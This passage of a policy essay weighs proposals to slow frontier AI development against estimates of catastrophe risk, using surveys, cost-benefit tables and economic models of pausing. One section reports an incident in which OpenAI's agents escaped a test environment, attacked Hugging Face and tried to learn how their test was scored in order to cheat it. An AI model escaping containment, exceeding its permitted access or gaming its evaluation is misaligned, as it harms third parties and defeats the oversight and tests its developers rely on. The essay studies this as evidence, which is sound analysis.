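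*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July 2026, is more modest. The employees say that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI improving faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing this down, because society "may need the option to buy time". They don't ask anyone to slow down now, as the blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers also disagree with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

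Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. First, he says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he does not say how likely this is.

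At the end of November, Amodei then proposed legislation. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that his proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to develop a better one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a pause.

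A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

| Proposal | What it asks for | What the argument starts from |
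|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training stronger systems | Possible harms, and developers' poor understanding of their systems |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Possible harms |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | A trend towards automated research, and "a real risk" |
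| Amodei, September and November 2026 | Slower progress, outside evaluators and waiting periods | Observed events, extended into the near future |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | A permanent ban and a temporary pause | Possible harms, supported by experts' warnings |

### What would count as neglect

None of these arguments depends on a stated probability. This omission alone doesn't show neglect, because people who disagree about the odds can sign the same letter only if it doesn't state any. Zvi thinks this is why the employees' letter didn't spell out the full threat.

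A better test is whether someone would demand the same measure if the danger were far less likely. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the Sanders bill, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Taken literally, his reasoning applies equally whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in a billion. Sanders came close to the same position in a December speech, where, according to International Business Times' *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, he accepted that his critics might be right but preferred to take precautions. But he also cited experts who think the danger is substantial, so likelihood plays some part in his argument.

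Amodei is less open to the charge of neglecting probability. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world and studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling more powerful ones. He changed his mind when the systems changed, and someone who responds to evidence in this way is paying attention to likelihood, even if he never gives a number.

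The charge of probability neglect doesn't apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because they think disaster is likely. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises their reasons. They argue that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, and that the goals developers specify in training won't remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. They also argue that engineers can't inspect a system's plans, because training "grows" the system and nobody designs its inner workings. Each of these claims is open to dispute, but a critic has to address them, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, they have overestimated the probability of disaster rather than ignored it.

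All the proposals also contain too little about how much slowing down would lower the probability of disaster. A 10 percent risk of extinction does not justify a pause that would leave the risk at 10 percent. Amodei comes closest to addressing this when he says that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

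Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and he therefore rejects comparing it to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He is right, so a decision-maker needs a probability for each course of action. If hurried development carried a 10 percent risk and more careful development a 6 percent risk, the case for care would rest on the difference of 4 percentage points.

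### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The largest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the details. In December 2024 the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The group published the results in September 2026.

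One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The researchers disagreed widely. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

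People at the leading companies have given some higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned with a similar warning. In interviews with twelve current and former employees of three AI laboratories, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda said it was at least 10 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the interviewers found the twelve through their own contacts and don't claim the sample is representative.

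The figure of 10 percent recurs, but it refers to different outcomes. Hubinger meant the death of every human within ten years. The AI Impacts question also covered a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Someone could answer 10 percent to that question and still think Hubinger's estimate is far too high.

Forecasters with good records on other questions have been much less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies predictions, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the experts' was 3 percent. These figures predate most of the recent progress in AI. In late spring 2026 the institute asked instead about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's people. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg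 article treats the institute's surveys as the best available attempt to estimate the risk. It says that AI will probably not kill us all but that the chances are still worryingly high.

Even the forecasters' 0.38 percent is 3,800 times the one-in-a-million chance of extinction that could justify a $20 billion precaution in the earlier cost-benefit example. By any of these estimates, concern about AI is not an overreaction to a negligible danger. The choice of estimate still matters for an expensive measure, because a ban that is worth its cost at 10 percent may not be worth it at 0.38 percent.

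*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a November survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result doesn't show what probability of disaster led them to that view.

### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic:

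- She can count how often similar events have happened. An insurer does this with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no past event is similar enough.
- She can calculate the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. Nobody has such a theory of AI.
- She can offer her own judgment. Then the sceptic has to trust her, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason why he should.

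A forecaster's record doesn't help much in judging her estimates of very unlikely events. Suppose she gives a 1 percent chance to events that really happen once in 10,000 times. It would take about 300 such forecasts to get fairly good evidence that her estimates were too high, because about three of the events should have happened if she were right, and probably none would have. No forecaster has a record of 300 comparable questions about extinction.

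The AI Impacts survey contains some evidence for their view. The researchers' answers implied an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't fully understand why. If a change of wording can move a forecast that far, a median of 10 percent for a harder question deserves little confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, seems to agree. He told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

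Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong objection to treating any particular figure as established, but it also undermines the charge of probability neglect, which depends on good evidence that the danger is small. If they are right, nobody has that evidence, and the situation is closer to Knightian uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments, which have to decide anyway, choose policies that would be worthwhile across the whole range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. The employees' request for tools to slow AI later could plausibly meet that standard, but a permanent ban could not.

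### What the public believes

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News about the risks of AI. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. These people may be overestimating the danger, but they believe it is likely, whereas some travellers after September 11 feared a danger they admitted was remote.

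It is less clear how seriously they mean it. In the same survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles describes people reading a warning about extinction and opening a chatbot within the hour. Some respondents may have only been expressing general unease to a pollster. Others may believe what they said but see nothing they can do, in which case they are underreacting.

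Support for slowing AI also looks high. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64 percent of people opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. But the first view includes neither the probability of harm nor what people would give up by waiting. Support for the Kyoto treaty fell sharply once a pollster put a monthly price on it, and support for slowing AI could fall in the same way.

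Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in 2025 on experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This shows that frightening messages can raise concern, but not that people neglect probability, because a headline may also persuade readers that the danger is more likely.

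To test for neglect, researchers would have to vary the odds, as Sunstein did with arsenic. They could tell some people that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and tell others 0.1 percent. Half of each group would read a plain description of the catastrophe and half a graphic one, and everyone would say how long a pause they would support. Neither the polls nor the headline experiments did this, so they can't show whether support for slowing AI depends on how likely supporters think a catastrophe is.

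### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

The Decoder reports that the Hugging Face attack began while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, and that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse requests. The agents found an unknown software flaw, escaped their closed environment and reached the internet. OpenAI says the agents had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat it.

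Whether this should raise anyone's estimate of catastrophe depends on how much more likely such an attack is if AI is heading for disaster than if it isn't. Suppose a woman thought the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent, and she thinks the attack is three times as likely in the dangerous case. Her new estimate should be

(0.10 × 3) / (0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 1) = 25 percent

If the attack is equally likely in both cases, her estimate should stay at 10 percent.

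People disagree about that ratio because they disagree about what caused the hacks of 2026. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions two explanations, an uncontrollable technology and "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Careless testing could let agents escape even if AI were fairly easy to control, so the second explanation implies a lower ratio. But it is only partly reassuring, because the same companies will build and test the more dangerous systems.

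The attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate on a harmful plan that nobody gave them, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence about extinction. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His forecast assumes that abilities will grow quickly while the tendency to misbehave stays about the same, and the attack can't establish either assumption.

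It was also a memorable event, the kind that the availability heuristic makes seem more likely. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and he later said that the world might have to pace AI development. His feelings probably influenced his timing, but he also had new information about his own company's systems, and his strong reaction doesn't make that evidence weaker.

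Two facts suggest that the concern is more than a reaction to one dramatic story. AI Impacts collected its estimates in December 2024, about nineteen months before the attack, so memories of it can't have inflated them. Other companies, including Anthropic, also later disclosed similar but less severe incidents, which makes it less likely that the attack was a freak accident. But judging how common such behaviour is also requires knowing how many comparable tests ended without a break-in, just as newspaper readers in 2001 needed to know how many people swam safely to judge the risk of shark attacks.

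Some arguments from recent events are much weaker. In his December speech, Sanders pointed to disruptions in air travel, banking and email, as well as security breaches by AI agents, and said they could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026). An airline outage is evidence about the danger from AI only if AI helped to cause it; otherwise it just makes a breakdown easier to imagine.

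### Vivid hopes

People who want AI to go faster can neglect probabilities too. Amodei wants to slow down, but he opens his September essay with his hopes for AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The story is moving, but it doesn't indicate how likely the cures are. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", without saying how likely anyone is to win or what they might lose in the process.

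The laboratory evidence that hope distorts judgment is mixed, since the kiss study failed to replicate. But both sides should meet the same standard. Amodei says that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small", and Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who asserts that the risks are large.

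A woman whose mother has an incurable disease has a strong reason to want faster AI progress. But to decide whether a six-month pause would be a mistake, she needs some idea of how likely AI is to produce a cure, how long the pause would delay it, and how much safer the pause would make her and her mother.

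## The costs and risks of slowing AI

If faster AI development would save lives, slowing it would lead to more deaths. Sunstein's point that risks lie on every side of a dispute therefore applies to AI as much as to heart drugs. Critics of slowing AI warn mainly of four harms: delayed medical and economic gains, an advantage for less careful rivals, a sudden jump when development resumes, and too much power for whoever enforces the slowdown.

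The size of each harm depends on who slows down. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while its rivals carry on. In a coordinated slowdown, the leading rivals agree to stop or slow down for a limited time. A ban applies to everyone and has no end date.

### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

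A break-even calculation shows how much safety a delay must buy to make up for such deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths, a one-year delay costs 60 million × *f* lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay breaks even when it cuts the chance of extinction by

60 million × f / 8 billion = 0.75 × f percentage points

This counts every present life equally. The table's life-years column instead counts each prevented death as 10 years gained and extinction as 40 years lost per person. The last column adds 80 billion future people who would never live if humanity went extinct.

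| Share of deaths AI would prevent (f) | Present lives | Present life-years | Present and future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 points | 0.19 points | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.09 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 0.02 points | 0.007 points |
| 1% | 0.008 points | 0.002 points | 0.0007 points |

If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, a small reduction in risk would make up for a year's delay. Even if AI would prevent every death, the delay would only have to lower the risk to 9.25 percent. But if the chance is 0.38 percent, as the forecasters estimated in 2022, and AI would prevent every death, removing the whole risk would not make up for the delay. If AI would prevent only 10 percent of deaths, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of that 0.38 percent risk.

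Counting life-years instead of lives favours delay, because most people who die are old and have few years left to lose. That advantage disappears if AI can make old people young again, since each of them would then gain as many years as anyone else it saves. Counting future generations favours delay much more strongly, because someone who counts trillions of future people would accept almost any sacrifice now for a tiny reduction in risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base policy on reasoning that demands so much of the present generation, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

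A delay that doesn't improve safety does net harm under every method of counting. At an *f* of 10 percent, each year of such delay loses 6 million lives. A delay can also prolong other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other new technologies. If it would remove a 0.05 percent annual chance of extinction from these dangers, each year of delay must reduce the risk from AI by another 0.05 percentage points to compensate.

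Nobody has good evidence about *f*. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade implies a high figure, but it is only a forecast. Bostrom doesn't expect systems just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. Even if AI's medical benefits took 20 years to reach their full size, a one-year delay would push back every stage, so the total loss would still equal one year of the full benefit. But *f* should include only what the delayed systems would add, because researchers could keep designing drugs with existing AI during a pause on training more powerful models.

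A pause by one company alone may lead to few extra deaths if its rivals would develop the same treatments almost as soon. A coordinated slowdown gives up more of the benefit, and a ban gives it up every year it lasts.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economic gains from AI also have to justify the danger. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a society that chooses how many years to use AI before stopping. In his main example, consumption grows by 10 percent a year with AI and not at all without it, but AI brings a 1 percent annual chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption.

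At first, another year of AI is worthwhile because it adds 10 percent to consumption, while the 1 percent risk of death is as bad as losing 6 percent. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the risk then cancels out the benefit of growth.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls, which ε measures in the table, as it did in OMB's formula for risk aversion. The row for 1.4, OMB's default, applies Jones's method to a value between the ones he used.

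| ε | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.4 | 9.6 | 2.6-fold | 9% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

A technical assumption about money determines whether the society accepts a one in three overall chance of extinction or only a 2 percent chance. If the annual risk of extinction were 2 percent instead of 1, the society should never use AI, because the first year's risk would be equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while AI would add only 10 percent.

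Jones also finds that the acceptable risk rises sharply if AI makes people live longer. Extra money matters less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so the case for developing AI quickly depends much more on medical advances than on higher incomes.

The basic model in *The AI Dilemma* leaves out two reasons for patience. Society can grow without AI, and it can use a pause to make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include both, which weakened the case for accepting high risks. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that some pauses were worthwhile where the original results had shown none.

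In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what reducing that risk is worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. That could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

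Jones is concerned with spending on safety, but his figures can also be used to estimate the cost of delay. Suppose AI would add 1 percentage point to economic growth every year. A one-year delay would leave incomes about 1 percent lower in every later year. If people discount those losses at 3 percent a year, after allowing for growth, they add up to about a third of a year's income. On Jones's figures, the delay would make up for that loss if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points.

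### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeded, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for life, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The answer is any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

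This result is startling, but it follows almost entirely from the 1,400 years. It also depends on the assumption that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom knows that most people would refuse a coin toss between death and twice their remaining lifespan, so he tries a formula in which extra years gradually lose value. But the loss is mild enough that someone who followed the formula would still accept a coin toss between death and three times their remaining lifespan.

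His next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of extinction from an immediate launch, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is optimal in the model. The table gives the formula's results for Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400.

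| Risk of launching now | Safety work cuts risk 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Bostrom finds that long waits before launching AI make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless when safety work is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. In an extreme case, where catastrophe is almost certain and safety work achieves nothing, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

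His death rate makes short delays look worse than they are. At 1 in 40, nearly 200 million people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year. The difference matters when the risk of launching is 10 percent. With Bostrom's death rate, waiting makes sense only if safety work cuts that risk by about 20 percent a year. With the actual death rate, about 6 percent a year is enough. (The error shrinks for delays of several decades, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.)

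Bostrom thinks safety research will achieve most once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it fully. In another version of his model, the length of the pause depends on safety tests. His approach would rule out an early ban but not a late slowdown. It also assumes that the system is safe enough to study and that its developers will pause before full release.

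In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position he finds in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationism and considers it abhorrent in present circumstances. In the forum discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its calculation to support developing AI quickly, even though it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he had considered only the interests of people alive today and wouldn't defend that as the correct view overall. The reply is fair, but it means that nobody can base policy on the 97 percent figure without first defending the view that future generations don't count.

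*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier paper, gave much lower figures. In its model, humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Binder worried that selfish people would accept more to save their own lives.

### Rivals who carry on

If a careful company pauses, a careless one may take the lead. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

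*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that profit from improving their technology, but each advance increases the chance of a disaster that ends both businesses. If the danger is small compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or don't trust each other to be rational, both may continue until the disaster happens.

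*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety improves at a steady rate. If the danger is large enough, the firms can pace themselves without government help, and faster safety progress makes this easier. Hidden work makes it harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and they would have more reason to slow down if they also cared about the public.

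Competition between countries raises the same problem. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. The results for the chance of catastrophe are striking:

- If both countries race, it is 80 percent.
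- If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, it is 29 percent.
- If both pause for 12 months, it is 27 percent.

In this model, a unilateral pause is almost as good as a joint one unless it lasts long enough for the follower to overtake the leader. A joint pause could last longer, and one of 24 months would reduce the risk to 7 percent.

These figures illustrate the mechanism, but they aren't forecasts. Gan takes the level of danger from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, whose example puts the risk of full-speed development at 75 percent. He also assumes that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses top human experts. If the second country's work remains dangerous after that, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

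Gan also finds that some rules reduce the leader's own risk but increase the world's overall risk. These rules slow the leader late in development, when its systems are most powerful and the follower can catch up.

An agreement solves part of this problem but becomes harder to keep over time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a country that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to under 6 after two years. The agreement remains worth keeping for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If it costs twice as much, the countries have no reason to sign. Gan had no evidence for the values he gave to survival and national power, so the exact dates are unreliable, but a permanent ban would need ever faster detection. As Bostrom notes, if some states refused to join a ban, development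 could also continue in the least cooperative ones.

### Computing power that builds up

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop companies from buying chips. When the pause ends, they could use the extra computing power to advance much faster than before, a problem known as overhang. The evidence for the first claim is good. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites research showing that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

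His equations can show how much of a pause the overhang would undo. In his scenario, companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts. Computing power quadruples every year, which doubles the speed of research. If companies paused for 12 months at the start and then returned to full speed, they would need only about 11 months for the same work, so they would finish about 5 months late instead of 12.

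A company that starts a year late can avoid the jump and keep to the original pace by using one eighth of its computing power for research instead of half. Regulators could require this and have the company put the rest into safety. Gan estimates that such a plan could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, while customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The estimate assumes that safety research is productive, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. Gan's main estimate is 8.3 percent a month, or about 64 percent a year, which is far above the rate at which waiting becomes worthwhile in Bostrom's model.

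Gan's model may also understate the danger of overhang. It gives an advance the same risk whether it takes a month or a year. Bostrom worries that a sudden jump would be more dangerous because people would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. But companies that can't train new models may buy fewer chips, so the overhang could be smaller than Gan assumes.

A unilateral pause creates little overhang worldwide, because other developers keep using their chips. A coordinated slowdown can create a large overhang unless the agreement also limits how fast companies resume. The main danger under a ban is that, if chips and methods keep improving, people might eventually be able to build superintelligence on ordinary computers, which no inspector could prevent.

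### The power to enforce a slowdown

Someone has to enforce a slowdown, and Bostrom fears that a strong enforcement system could push the world towards totalitarian rule. A government might also exempt its own military. Secret projects would then continue with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Other critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that regulation could protect the profits of the companies already in the lead.

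Nobody has tried to enforce a pause on AI, so the evidence consists mainly of comparisons with other technologies. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China declare their chips, let inspectors audit data centres, and allow large training runs only at inspected sites. This resembles arms control more than a police state, because it applies to a limited number of very large buildings. Enforcement would become much more intrusive if a ban lasted until people could run dangerous systems at home.

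A race to build superintelligence can also concentrate power, because the first company or country to succeed may gain more control over other people than any inspectorate would have. A critic therefore has to compare the power regulators would hold during a slowdown with the power the winner of a race would hold.

A unilateral pause is the least likely to become permanent by accident, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium needs officials with the authority to enforce it, and politicians might extend it for too long. A worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent by accident, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere else.

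### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against restricting AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and doubt that anyone can estimate the risk that it will cause extinction. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies must turn new methods into useful products, and hospitals, factories and offices must then reorganize their work around them. They think this slow pace will give people time to find and correct most problems.

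Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. Such limits are hard to enforce, and they leave society dependent on a few companies, so that one failure can do widespread damage. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. For example, governments could strengthen computer security or require companies to report accidents.

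Sunstein objected to Wildavsky that only some systems are resilient. Humanity could not recover from extinction the way a hospital can recover from a cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer depends on their belief that AI won't advance suddenly beyond human control.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disputed that belief in 2025, arguing that people have taken up AI unusually fast and that AI companies can use their own systems to speed up research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. The Hugging Face attack supports them on one point, because OpenAI's agents did damage during an internal test, before most customers had access to the stronger model. It also supports the case for resilience, since better containment might have stopped the agents.

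Slow adoption also weakens the argument that a pause would delay AI's benefits. If hospitals need ten years to make good use of the AI they already have, delaying the next model by a year may hardly delay their patients' treatment.

### Comparing the two sides

The strong precautionary principle would forbid both developing AI and slowing it. A regulator can still compare them by expressing each cost of delay as the reduction in extinction risk that would make up for it. These figures for a one-year coordinated slowdown are only an illustration:

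| Cost of one year's delay | Assumption | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| Lost income | AI would add 1 point to annual growth | 0.30 points |
| Other extinction risks | AI would remove a 0.05% annual risk | 0.05 points |
| Rivals, overhang and concentrated power | The delay adds this much risk | 0.40 points |
| Total | | About 1.1 points |

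Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 10 percent and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of delay cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, the second by 1.6, the third by 1.3 and the fourth by 1.0. If each year of delay does as much harm as adding 1.1 points of extinction risk, the slowdown should last three years. If the chance of extinction is only 0.38 percent, there should be no slowdown.

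A unilateral pause could fail a cost-benefit test even if the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If the pause let a careless rival take the lead and so raised the risk by 2 percentage points, that increase alone would cancel the first year's gain. A permanent ban is hard to justify on these figures because the safety gain shrinks every year while the cost continues. A ban makes more sense for someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that disaster is very likely with present methods, and who expects safety research to make little difference.

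The share of the risk that a year of safety work removes is both the most uncertain figure and the most important one. If that share were a twentieth instead of a fifth, the first year of delay would cut a 10 percent risk by only half a percentage point, and the slowdown would do more harm than good.

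## Whether a catastrophic-harm principle supports slowing AI

Any estimate of how long an AI slowdown should last depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. Sunstein proposed his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle partly for such cases, and his 2024 article on unknown probabilities uses AI as an example.

### What Sunstein says about AI

Two of Sunstein's remarks in the article seem to conflict. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". He also lists AI among the problems that can justify strong protective measures when nobody knows the probability of catastrophe and waiting would be imprudent.

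The remarks are compatible because a measure can be strong without eliminating the worst case. A government could require outside testing or a waiting period and keep most of AI's benefits, whereas a permanent ban on the most capable systems would lose many of those benefits. Sunstein doesn't say how strong the measures should be. He even allows for maximax, choosing the option with the best possible outcome, when two options have similar downsides and one has a far better upside. Someone who thinks humanity could face a catastrophe with or without AI could use that rule to argue for faster development.

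Earlier inventions did not cause horrific harm, but he also shares John Maynard Keynes's doubts about assuming that the future will be similar. However, he notes that defenders of maximin used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples, which now look "badly out of date".

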